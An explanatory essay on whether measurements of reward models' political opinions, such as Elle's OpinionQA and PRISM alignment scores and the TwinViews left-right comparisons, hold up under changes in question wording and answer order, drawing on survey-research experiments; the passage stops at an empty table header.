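# Whether reward model opinion measurements survive changes in question wording and response order

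## What is a reward model, and in what sense could it have an opinion?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers train it on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. They then use these rewards to train a second model, the policy, which is the language model that users talk to. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

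The policy learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly, so the scores can affect which side it takes on questions where people disagree. If a user asks whether the government should raise taxes on high incomes, and the reward model scores "yes" above "no", training pushes the policy towards "yes". Researchers have begun to give reward models opinion-survey questions to see whose views the scores favour. The results resemble opinions, but they could also come from how the researchers phrased the question, listed the answers or converted the scores. Telling these apart starts with understanding what a reward is and what it leaves out.

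### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

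OpenAI built InstructGPT this way before ChatGPT. For the middle step, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model began as a copy of a language model. Ouyang and colleagues removed its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and trained the rest to output one number for the prompt and response together.

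Two labellers picked the same response about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups in the training data. So the scores generalised to new people, although those people belonged to the same small, screened team. Ouyang and colleagues say the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than human values at large.

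Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the prompts, and none of the other categories, such as brainstorming, chat and summarising, was for politics or survey questions. A score for an answer about immigration was therefore probably extrapolated from comparisons on quite different subjects.

The basic method has stayed the same since then. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard reward model still reads the prompt and the whole response and keeps only the output at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The source of the preference labels has changed more, since they may now come from a prompted language model as well as from people. RLHF has also become one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. They use reward models where no such check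 exists, which clearly includes contested questions. *RRC* (2026) used reward models for open-ended chat for this reason, training them on 40,500 labelled comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

A pile of comparisons is not yet a set of scores. To get from one to the other, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Take a prompt x and two responses, A and B. Write r(x, A) and r(x, B) for their rewards and d for the gap, r(x, A) − r(x, B). The probability that a judge prefers A is then

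P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If "yes" has a reward of 2.0 on the tax question and "no" has a reward of 0.5, the gap is 1.5. The formula then predicts that a judge will choose "yes" about 82% of the time, because 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%.

Training works backwards from the labellers' choices to the rewards. The developers feed the network a pair of responses and the labeller's choice, then compute a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the labeller picked "yes" and 1.70 if the labeller picked "no", in which case the training step shifts the network's weights to shrink the gap between the two rewards. Over thousands of pairs, the rewards settle at values whose differences fit the labellers' choices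 about as well as the network allows.

The 82% could arise because about four labellers in five would always choose "yes", or because every labeller would choose it about four times in five. Both cases produce roughly the same gap, so nobody can tell from the rewards whether the labellers were divided or unsure.

The same gap also affects the policy's answers. Developers train the policy to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting language model, with β setting the penalty's weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r / β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The odds of "yes" against "no" therefore grow by a factor of exp(1.5 / β). If the starting model wrote each answer half the time,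 β = 1 moves "yes" to 82% and β = 0.5 moves it to 95%. At β = 0.1 the odds exceed three million to one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a mild lean in the reward model can still become a near-certain answer in the policy.

### What the formula leaves undetermined

Now add 10 to both rewards. "Yes" has 12.0 and "no" has 10.5, the gap is still 1.5, and the predicted probability is still 82%. No comparison between the two answers could reveal that anything had changed. Every training comparison sets two responses to the same prompt against each other, so the added number can even differ from prompt to prompt:

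r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Here y is any response and c(x) is any quantity that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt have the same c(x) in their rewards, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a c(x), and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The policy stays the same because adding c(x) multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

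Rewards for answers to different questions therefore can't be compared directly. If "strongly agree" earns 3.1 on a statement about gun control and 1.4 on a statement about immigration, the reward model doesn't necessarily favour the gun control statement more, because the two rewards may include different constants. Rewording a question or reordering its answers also creates a new prompt with its own constant. If the reward for "yes" drops from 2.0 to 0.7 after a rewording, that alone doesn't show a change in preference, since the reward for "no" may have dropped just as far. Only a change in how the answers rank by reward, or in the gaps between their rewards, can show that the rewording mattered.

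Developers sometimes fix the constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their rewards so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero. This sets one constant for the whole model, but the scores for one prompt can still shift relative to those for another. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) shows that recovering a unique set of scores requires both such a convention and a chain of comparisons connecting all the items. Comparisons within prompts cannot provide that chain because they never link one prompt to another. A neural network shares its weights across prompts, which ties the scores together somewhat, but *ResponseRank* (2025) still concludes that comparisons are meaningful only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

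Pairwise training, unlike training on ratings of single responses, does not determine the overall level of a model's scores for a prompt, but that level can still hold useful information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to pick the top 30% of responses from a pool that covered 378 prompts. It then subtracted from each score the average reward of some reference responses to the same prompt, which cancels c(x), and picked again. The second selection was worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a human helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, and the largest loss came from a model trained on pairwise comparisons. This result is about helpfulness, so anyone who wants to compare rewards across survey questions would have to show that the levels mean something there too.

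### What an opinion can be here

A reward model can be said to have an opinion on a contested question if it consistently gives one answer a higher reward than another, whether or not it has beliefs, understanding or sincerity. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, takes a similar approach, scoring each possible answer to a survey question and treating the pattern of scores as the model's view.

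Two reward models with the same preference rankings can produce different policies, contrary to Elle's further claim that they always produce the same one. Under the solution above, at β = 1, a reward gap of 1.5 moves an evenly split policy to 82% for the higher-scoring answer, while a gap of 0.15 moves it only to 54%. The ranking gives the direction of an opinion, and the size of the gap determines how much that opinion changes the policy.

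"Consistently" in the definition has to mean more than giving a consistent ranking, because a reward model scores each response with a single number, and numbers can always be ranked. People's preferences sometimes can't be, since a group might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition under which Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of preferences: the log odds of the preferences must sum to zero around every such loop. When the condition fails, training still produces a ranking, but not one the labellers held.

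The same paper raises a more troublesome point for opinion research. If inattentive labellers fall back on a habit, such as choosing the more concise answer, Bradley–Terry scores can represent that habit perfectly. A reward model could then rank "no" above a longer, more qualified "yes" on many questions, even though the pattern has no political content.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply. One small model gave "LOVE" 4.56 and "murderers" −9.50. It is reassuring that "LOVE" scored higher, but the gap, taken literally, means odds of more than a million to one that "LOVE" is the preferred reply, which no realistic collection of human labels could have established. A reward model gives precise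 scores even to replies far from its training comparisons, so the precision of a score doesn't indicate how much evidence supports it.

An opinion attributed to a reward model differs in kind from one attributed to a language model that writes answers. With the language model, the researcher asks a question and either reads the reply or looks at the probability of each possible answer. A written reply may be a refusal or match none of the options. When Christian and colleagues tried using probabilities for their one-word question, common tokens such as "The" and "A" dominated the top of the list, although they allow that a different prompt might have helped. A reward model avoids both problems because the researcher supplies the answers and the model scores each one, which Elle gives as a reason for studying reward models. But a reward model never answers anything itself. Its score describes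 the reward a policy would get for writing a given reply, and it will score any reply, even a silly one.

### Reliability and construct validity

Social scientists judge a measurement by its reliability and construct validity. Reliability is how consistent its results are when someone repeats it or changes a detail that should not matter. Construct validity is how well it captures the property it is named after. The idea of construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

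*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses height to illustrate the difference between errors that average out and errors that don't. If someone's height is measured several times with a ruler, the readings will differ a little because the ruler tilts or the eye slips, but averaging enough readings cancels these errors. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. Someone who exaggerates their height as 183 centimetres will list the same figure tomorrow, and averaging over many profiles won't correct the overstatement. A reward model's habit of rewarding concise answers would distort its opinion score in the same way, however many survey questions a researcher added.

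Applied to reward models, the two words cover three claims. The weakest is that the model gives the same text the same score each time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, defines reliability this way, as the stability of scores over time. A reward model meets this standard almost automatically, because the same text put through the same weights gives very nearly the same number. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses from three models on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, the new rewards correlated with the old at 0.9996 or higher. That consistency would be remarkable in a person who answered a survey twice, but in a reward model it shows only that the arithmetic works.

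A stronger claim is that the result survives irrelevant changes, for example that "yes" still outranks "no" after the question is paraphrased. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also counts equivalent results across prompts with the same meaning as part of reliability. A reward model can easily fail this test, since each paraphrase is a new input and pairwise training doesn't compare responses across prompts. Deciding which changes are irrelevant also takes judgement, because a rewording that changes the meaning ought to change the answer.

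Most readers want to know whether the score measures the opinion it is named after. Suppose "yes" scores higher than "no" on the tax question under every paraphrase and in every order. The model might be rewarding support for redistribution, or it might be rewarding agreement with whatever the question proposes. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking whether the government should cut those taxes and checking whether "no" now scores higher. Language-model benchmarks often lack this kind of evidence, which is called evidence of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, found that 53.4% presented such evidence and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

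## How have reward models' opinions been measured, and what was found?

Researchers have measured reward models' opinions in two ways. One is to compare the rewards a model gives to left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic. The other is to have the model score every answer to a survey question and see whose answers the scores resemble.

Both approaches follow from a finding about language models. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. Models that had only learned to predict internet text answered most like moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback answered more like liberals and people with high incomes and more education, although a similarly trained model from AI21 Labs did not shift. Reward models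 convey human feedback to the language model during training, so such a shift could begin with them.

### Left and right statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to write TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair has one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In a pair on clean energy, the left-leaning statement is that it will bring jobs and "a more sustainable future", and the right-leaning one is that subsidies "distort the market and waste taxpayer money".

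Fulay and colleagues found that three existing reward models all gave the left-leaning statements a higher average reward than the right-leaning ones. Relative to the spread of the scores, the gap was widest in UltraRM, the largest of the three models with 13 billion parameters. The models also had different training data, so size may not be the reason.

The models' political lean varied a lot by topic. Using a regression on the scores of all three models, Fulay and colleagues estimated that left-leaning statements scored about 1.4 points higher than right-leaning ones on climate change and 0.35 points higher on immigration. On taxation, they estimated that right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 points higher.

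Reward models can lean left even when they aren't trained on human preferences. Fulay and colleagues trained language models of three sizes as reward models on each of four datasets of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements received higher rewards on average than right-leaning ones. The cause is unknown, but most of the result probably isn't explained by stylistic features that false and right-leaning statements share, such as more frequent use of "not". Fulay and colleagues tested this by training a much simpler model that uses only runs of up to three words, and it showed a similar lean on just one of the four datasets.

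The clean energy pair also shows a weakness of TwinViews. The left-leaning statement is cheerful and the right-leaning one is a complaint, so a reward model that scores cheerful text higher would appear to lean left on this pair, whatever its political leaning. Fulay and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to keep each pair similar in style and length, but acknowledge they can't rule out a systematic difference. A small language model they used to label the statements gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal and the right-leaning ones an average 65% probability of being conservative. Either the right-leaning statements were less distinctly partisan, or the small model was worse at recognising them.

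Researchers need more than a higher score for left-leaning statements to identify the people whose views a reward model favours. They also need real people's answers to the same questions, which Santurkar and colleagues had already assembled.

### The survey questions and the models

The OpinionQA dataset contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. Between about 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each survey. They also gave their age, income, religion and other details, so researchers can work out how each of 60 groups answered. Pew tests its wording in focus groups and trial interviews, so these questions are more carefully worded than most that a computer scientist would write. But Pew wrote them for people, and some don't apply to a reward model, such as the one about whether robots or computers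 will do "the type of work that you do".

Elle tested seven open reward models, including UltraRM, on 493 of the questions, all of which have answers with a natural order. The models all date from 2023, and Elle ran them between March and November 2024. They were already fairly old when Elle's paper appeared at a conference in November 2025. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) have since examined ten leading open models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, though with psycholinguistic data instead of survey questions.

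### From rewards to an opinion distribution

Elle's example item mentions a forecast that Black, Asian, Hispanic and other minority Americans will together form a majority by 2050, and asks what this will mean for the country. The template turns the item into three lines of text, with the question on the first, the full list of numbered options on the second, and one option as the answer on the third. The reward model scores this text, and Elle repeats the scoring with each of the other options as the answer. Elle leaves out the option of refusing to answer.

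A function called the softmax then turns the rewards into shares that add up to one:

share of an option = exp(its reward) / sum of exp(reward) over all the options

The table shows the calculation for the example item. The rewards are invented, as are the answers of a group of people for comparison.

| Option | Reward | Model's share | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A very good thing | 1.0 | 19% | 15% |
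| 2. A somewhat good thing | 2.0 | 52% | 25% |
| 3. A somewhat bad thing | 0.0 | 7% | 20% |
| 4. A very bad thing | −1.0 | 3% | 10% |
| 5. Neither a good nor bad thing | 1.0 | 19% | 30% |

With two options, the softmax is the Bradley–Terry formula. The five texts differ only in their last line, so they share one prompt, and the arbitrary constant in that prompt's rewards cancels out.

Elle calls the shares the model's opinion distribution and compares them with the shares of people who chose each option, but the two kinds of share mean different things. A quarter of the group chose "a somewhat good thing", whereas the model's 52% comes from the gaps between five rewards. As with any Bradley–Terry scores, those gaps can't distinguish disagreement among labellers from uncertainty within each one. All of Elle's alignment scores depend on the choice to treat the model's shares as a population's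 answers.

### Comparing the model with people

Elle's alignment score, which extends that of Santurkar and colleagues, is the average over all questions of

1 − (distance between the two distributions / largest possible distance)

A score of 1 means the distributions match perfectly, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible. For OpinionQA, Elle uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work is the share moved times the number of steps it moves.

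Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because it accounts for the order of the answers on a scale. Suppose everyone in a group picks "a great deal" on a four-option scale that ends in "not at all". A model that puts its whole share on the second option, "a fair amount", is one step away and gets an alignment of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that puts its whole share on "not at all" is three steps away and gets 0. A distance that ignored order would treat the two models as equally wrong.

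The fifth option in the example item, "neither", has no obvious place on such a scale. Santurkar and colleagues place options like this at the average of the others, which is 2.5 here and gives an alignment of 0.91 with the invented shares above. Placing "neither" at 5, where the template lists it, would put it further from "very good" than "very bad" is, and the alignment would fall to 0.84. The choice of coding can therefore change an item's score by 0.07 even when the rewards stay the same.

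Elle's other source of opinions is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with 21 language models. They asked each person to have two conversations on anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants rated the models' replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 27,172 interactions, each made up of one message from a person and the replies to it.

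Elle treats every interaction as a question. The replies have no natural order, so Elle uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far each of the two distributions lies from their average. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

PRISM is much less like an opinion survey than OpinionQA. Thousands of people answered each Pew question, but each PRISM message came from one person, so we can't calculate what share of respondents held each opinion. Elle doesn't explain how the slider ratings became an opinion distribution. A high rating could also mean that a reply was helpful or well written, although Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings.

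### Large differences between models

On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models. On both datasets, absolute alignment depended mainly on the reward model and much less on the group Elle compared it with.

Elle suggests that more capable models might align better, but the size of the reward gaps could also explain much of the difference. Gaps of around 0.1 produce almost even shares, while gaps of around 5 put nearly everything on one answer. Santurkar and colleagues saw such lopsided shares in a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer and matched the US public less well than an older model without feedback training. Low absolute alignment can therefore mean that a model favours an unpopular answer or that it favours a popular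 one too strongly.

### Agreement about groups

Elle puts more weight on relative alignment. Elle ranked the demographic groups by their alignment with each reward model and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On OpinionQA, the correlation averaged 0.67 over all pairs of models. People with incomes below $30,000 and people who identified with a party other than the main ones tended to rank high. People with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups ranked low.

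Elle concludes that the reward models align best with people from the American South with less formal education. OpinionQA defines each group by a single attribute, so this conclusion combines separate results for Southerners and for people with less education. It doesn't show that less educated Southerners in particular are the best match.

Six of the seven models rank the groups in nearly the same way, but UltraRM's ranking is unrelated to theirs. In the 15 pairs of models without UltraRM, the correlations run from 0.79 to 0.99 and average 0.92. In the six pairs with UltraRM, they run from −0.08 to 0.16 and average 0.05. The average of 0.67 across all 21 pairs is misleading because it falls between these two ranges.

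Elle also tested the reward models on StereoSet, a dataset that offers three continuations of a sentence about, for example, an Arab man. One continuation fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant, such as "My dog wants a walk." UltraRM scored the irrelevant continuation highest only 19% of the time, less often than any other model, which is evidence against dismissing it as a bad model. But it also chose the stereotype most often, at 46%. Beaver chose the irrelevant continuation 34% of the time, about as often as random guessing would, yet its ranking of the groups correlates with those of the other five models at between 0.79 and 0.88. Since Beaver shares the common ranking but could barely tell sense from nonsense on StereoSet, the ranking may not come from shared opinions.

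Agreement between the models also depends on the kind of group. The table gives their average correlation for some of Elle's categories, and for the matching PRISM categories where they exist.

| Category | Number of groups in OpinionQA | OpinionQA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 0.91 | – |
| Political party | 4 | 0.83 | – |
| Age | 4 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Marital status | 6 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
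| Region | 4 | 0.45 | – |
| Gender | 2 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Education | 6 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| US citizenship | 2 | 0.05 | – |

The conclusion about Southerners and education is based on two categories where the models agree only moderately. The evidence for income is much better, because the models rank the five groups almost identically.

The very low figure for citizenship means less than it seems to. With only two groups, a pair of models either agrees completely, for a correlation of 1, or disagrees completely, for −1. An average of 0.05 results when five models align better with one group and two with the other, since 11 pairs then agree and 10 disagree. The 0.43 for gender corresponds to a split of six to one, so the difference between the two figures comes from a single model changing sides.

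Elle says the same trends appear in PRISM, but agreement there is clearly weaker. The 21 correlations average about 0.43, and UltraRM no longer stands out. Agreement on age, marital status, gender and education is much lower than on OpinionQA, while agreement on ethnicity is higher. The two datasets cover different people and different kinds of question, so their results needn't match, but a lasting preference for certain groups ought to show up in both.

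Elle also reports a Friedman test, which checks whether several rankings agree more than random rankings would. Oddly, the paper gives the same statistic, about 295.7, for both datasets. This statistic can be worked out from the number of groups k, the number of models m and the average correlation r:

Friedman statistic = (k − 1) × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The formula gives about 296 for OpinionQA, which has 60 groups, seven models and an average correlation of 0.669, and this fits the reported figure. PRISM also has 60 groups, but its lower average correlation would give about 210 if Elle ran the same test, so the reported PRISM figure is probably a copying error. A value of 210 would still be far too large to come from random rankings, so the error would not change Elle's conclusion that the models agree more than they would by chance.

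### Telling the model whose views to reflect

Elle then tried to move the scores towards particular groups by adding a line about a person before each question. The line was a short description of the person, an instruction to answer as that person would, or an earlier survey question with the person's answer. Almost none of the effects were statistically significant, and most models' scores matched a group better without the added line. Santurkar and colleagues had used the same three methods on language models, most of which moved modestly towards the group.

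An instruction to answer as a Republican changes which answer is appropriate, so a reward model that uses the whole text should change its scores when that instruction is added. If the scores hardly change, the model's preferences might be firm enough to withstand the instruction. But the scores may also depend little on the rest of the prompt, including the survey question.

### The case for surveying reward models

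Elle's argument for surveying reward models begins with the difficulty of surveying language models. A language model may refuse to answer, give an answer that isn't listed, or answer differently the next time. Researchers can avoid repeated sampling by reading the probabilities of its answers, but the model divides its probability among different ways of saying the same thing. "Yes" can have a low probability because "certainly" and "of course" are counted separately. A reward model has none of these problems because it scores each option separately.

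Reward models are also closer to the source of the problem, which is a strong reason to study them even for someone who doubts the results so far. Developers use them to train policies, so an audit could find a lean before it reaches users. According to Elle, training depends on how a reward model ranks responses, so measuring that ranking measures what the policy will learn from. Santurkar and colleagues, by contrast, left open whether a language model's multiple-choice answers carry over to ordinary conversation.

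The practical advantages are smaller than they seem, however. Santurkar and colleagues found that language models seldom refused multiple-choice questions, with rates as low as 1–2% for some models. Elle's method still depends on a prompt, and Elle compared alternative formats on only one question. A survey that leaves out the refusal option also cannot detect a reward model's preference for not taking sides. On BBQ, a set of questions that tests for stereotypes, both Pythia models tended to score "unknown" above the other answers, while Beaver never did. A policy trained with a Pythia model might therefore learn to avoid taking sides.

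A more basic problem with the argument about rankings is that it concerns how a reward model ranks answers, while Elle's main finding is about how alignment ranks groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 90% of another answer "yes" to a question. A reward model that scores "yes" 0.4 above "no" gives "yes" a 60% share, matching the first group, while one that scores it 2.2 higher gives it 90%, matching the second. Both models rank "yes" above "no", but they rank the groups in opposite orders. Training never uses the ranking of groups, so agreement about groups can't by itself show that two reward models would train a policy toward the same opinions.

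A more direct test would check whether a reward model agrees with the choices members of each group make between responses. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (2025) examined agreement between reward models and user groups across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity, and found significant differences between groups.

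## How much do wording and answer order change what people say in surveys?

The public's answers depend partly on how a survey asks the question, so they are not a fixed target for comparison with a reward model. Changing a few words in a question has shifted the share of people giving a particular answer by more than 40 percentage points, and reversing a list of options has shifted it by 17 points. Most effects are much smaller. Survey researchers have measured these effects since the 1940s, and their experiments provide a method for testing reward models and a sense of how much change to expect.

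### The split-ballot experiment

Asking everyone two versions of a question is a poor way to test its wording, because people may remember their first answer and repeat it. In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly split the sample in half and ask each half a different version. The two halves should hold much the same opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be responsible. With 500 people in each half, chance alone seldom produces a gap of more than about 6 percentage points.

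Comparing the two versions shows how far the totals moved. It can't show who would have answered differently, because nobody saw both versions, and it can't show which version comes closer to what people really think. A reward model keeps no memory of earlier inputs, so a researcher can have the same model score both versions and see every change.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Donald Rugg published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1941. He asked half the sample "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and replaced "allow" with "forbid" for the other half. Someone who would not allow the speeches ought to want to forbid them, so opposition should have been the same in both halves. Frankovic reports in the CBS News article *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% would "not allow" the speeches but only 54% would "forbid" them.

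Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, asked Americans the same question in both wordings in December 1983. Their data works out to 37% who would not allow the speeches and 19% who would forbid them. Americans had become far more tolerant of the speeches over four decades, but the gap between the two wordings had hardly changed.

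Other versions of the question have given less consistent results. In a 1989 US survey, 32% would not allow marriages between black and white people, while 19% would forbid them. In the same year, 35% would not allow a speech by an admitted communist, and 34% would forbid it. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, reviewed the repetitions of Rugg's experiment and found that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between questions. An earlier meta-analysis by Holleman had found a large average effect with a wide spread around it.

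Kamoen and colleagues found the same variability with other pairs of opposites. In each of their 12 experiments in Dutch, about 200 people read a text and rated it on words such as "personal" or "impersonal". For five of the 13 word pairs, readers were reliably more willing to reject the negative word than to accept the positive one. Readers rated a text 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. But the ratings differed even more from one experiment to another, with a standard deviation of 0.81, so a single new experiment could easily miss the effect.

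Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concludes that people bring similar attitudes to the "forbid" and "allow" questions but translate them into "yes" and "no" differently. Someone who mildly dislikes speeches against democracy may want neither to ban them nor to endorse them, and so answer "no" to both questions. These answers contradict each other only if "forbid" and "not allow" mean exactly the same thing. A reward model that scores "no" higher under both wordings might therefore be reproducing an ordinary human pattern, and a researcher would need other evidence before calling its opinion unstable.

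### "Welfare" and help for the poor

Some rewordings change what the question is about. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (Rasinski, 1988) analysed experiments from 1984 to 1986 that gave different respondents different wordings of these questions. In 1985, 65.2% said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", while 19.8% said so of "welfare". In 1986, the figures were 62.8% and 23.1%.

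People may have a coherent opinion on the matter despite the 45-point gap, because "welfare" refers to particular government programmes, and somebody can think those programmes wasteful while wanting more help for the poor. Tom Smith, who studied the 1984 experiment, suggested that "welfare" reminds people of mismanagement and undeserving recipients. A reward model that gave identical scores under both wordings would be more consistent than the public, but perhaps only because its scores didn't reflect a distinction that people make.

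Wording changes usually affect answers less when the subject stays the same. When "caring for the poor" replaced "assistance to the poor" in 1984, the share saying the country spent "too little" rose from 64.1% to 69.6%. When asked about "advancing space exploration", 39.3% thought the country spent too much, compared with 44.2% when asked about "space exploration". The wording change for cities falls somewhere between a change of tone and a change of subject. In 1985, 20.8% wanted more spending on "assistance to big cities", compared with 45.7% for "solving the problems of big cities".

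### Agreeing with statements and inventing opinions

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. To measure it, Krosnick and Schuman asked half of a 1975 sample whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. The other half had to choose between the two. About 56% agreed with the statement, but only 41% of those given the choice blamed individuals. Three repetitions produced gaps of 12 to 24 percentage points.

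Acquiescence pushes answers towards "yes", whereas the "forbid" and "allow" questions produce too many "no" answers. Kamoen and colleagues describe a study in which people were more willing to agree with a positive statement than to disagree with its negative version, but only for seven of the 12 statements. No standard correction would therefore work for every question. A researcher who wants to know whether a reward model favours agreement has to measure it on the questions being used.

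The options offered also affect whether people take a side. When Krosnick and Schuman asked in 1976 whether penalties for using marijuana should be stricter or less strict, about 10% volunteered that the penalties should stay the same. When the interviewer offered "about the same" as an option, 23% chose it.

An answer to a survey question doesn't prove that the person already had an opinion on the subject. The psychologist George Bishop asked people for their views on repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law Bishop had made up. According to *Other problems with polls*, a page from a psychology textbook, about a third gave an opinion for or against. Offering "no opinion" as an answer cut this to 10% at most. Some who gave an opinion may have been guessing at what such a law would do, in which case their answers reflected a more general view of government.

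### The order of the options

Response order can make people choose an option more often when it comes early in a list (a primacy effect) or when it comes late (a recency effect). Primacy is more common when people read the options and recency when they hear them, although *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) describes many of the findings as apparently inconsistent.

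The 1984 General Social Survey provides a clear case of primacy, the tendency to choose options listed early. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities that a child might have and asked them to choose the three most desirable. About two-thirds of the sample saw the standard list, and the rest saw it in reverse. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) reports that 65.7% chose honesty when it was third on the card, compared with 48.4% when it was third from the end. Honesty ranked first in both versions, but other rankings changed. Good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh when it moved from the top of the card to the bottom, while being considerate rose from sixth to third.

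The order effect almost disappeared when interviewers next asked for the three least important qualities. By then people had studied the card, and only 10 of the 13 qualities were left to choose from. Order seems to matter most when people choose from a long, unfamiliar list of attractive options.

People surveyed by telephone are more likely to choose the last option they hear. In 1982, Krosnick and Schuman asked whether US oil would run out in about 15 years or whether there would still be plenty in 25 years. About 15% expected it to run out when the interviewer read that option first, and 28% when the interviewer read it last.

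Researchers often repeat experiments because the first results were striking, so these examples may not show the usual size of the effect. For a better estimate, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, collected 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone polls between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two options, and Gallup reversed their order for half the sample. On average, an option gained 2.19 points from coming last. This recency effect was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments, and the opposite, a primacy effect, was significant in 1.8%.

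The average order effect is small, but some questions show much larger effects. With a typical sample of 853 people, an order effect has to reach about 6 or 7 points to be statistically significant, and roughly one question in five had an effect that large.

Response order is easy to confuse with question order, the order in which a survey asks its questions. In 1979, Krosnick and Schuman asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. About 68% said yes when this question came first, but 49% did when it followed a question about abortion in the case of a serious defect in the baby. The earlier question may have made not wanting more children seem like a weaker reason.

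A Cold War experiment produced an even bigger change. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, report that 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Most had said yes to that question, and fairness then seemed to require letting communist reporters in too.

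Researchers normally give a reward model one item at a time, so no earlier question can influence the scores. Elle's attempt to steer reward models is an exception, because it added an earlier survey question and a person's answer. Researchers can still test the effect of reversing the answer options on any item whose template lists them all.

The table gives the results of all 27 experiments that Krosnick and Schuman ran between 1974 and 1984.

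| Change to the survey | Subject | Experiments | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
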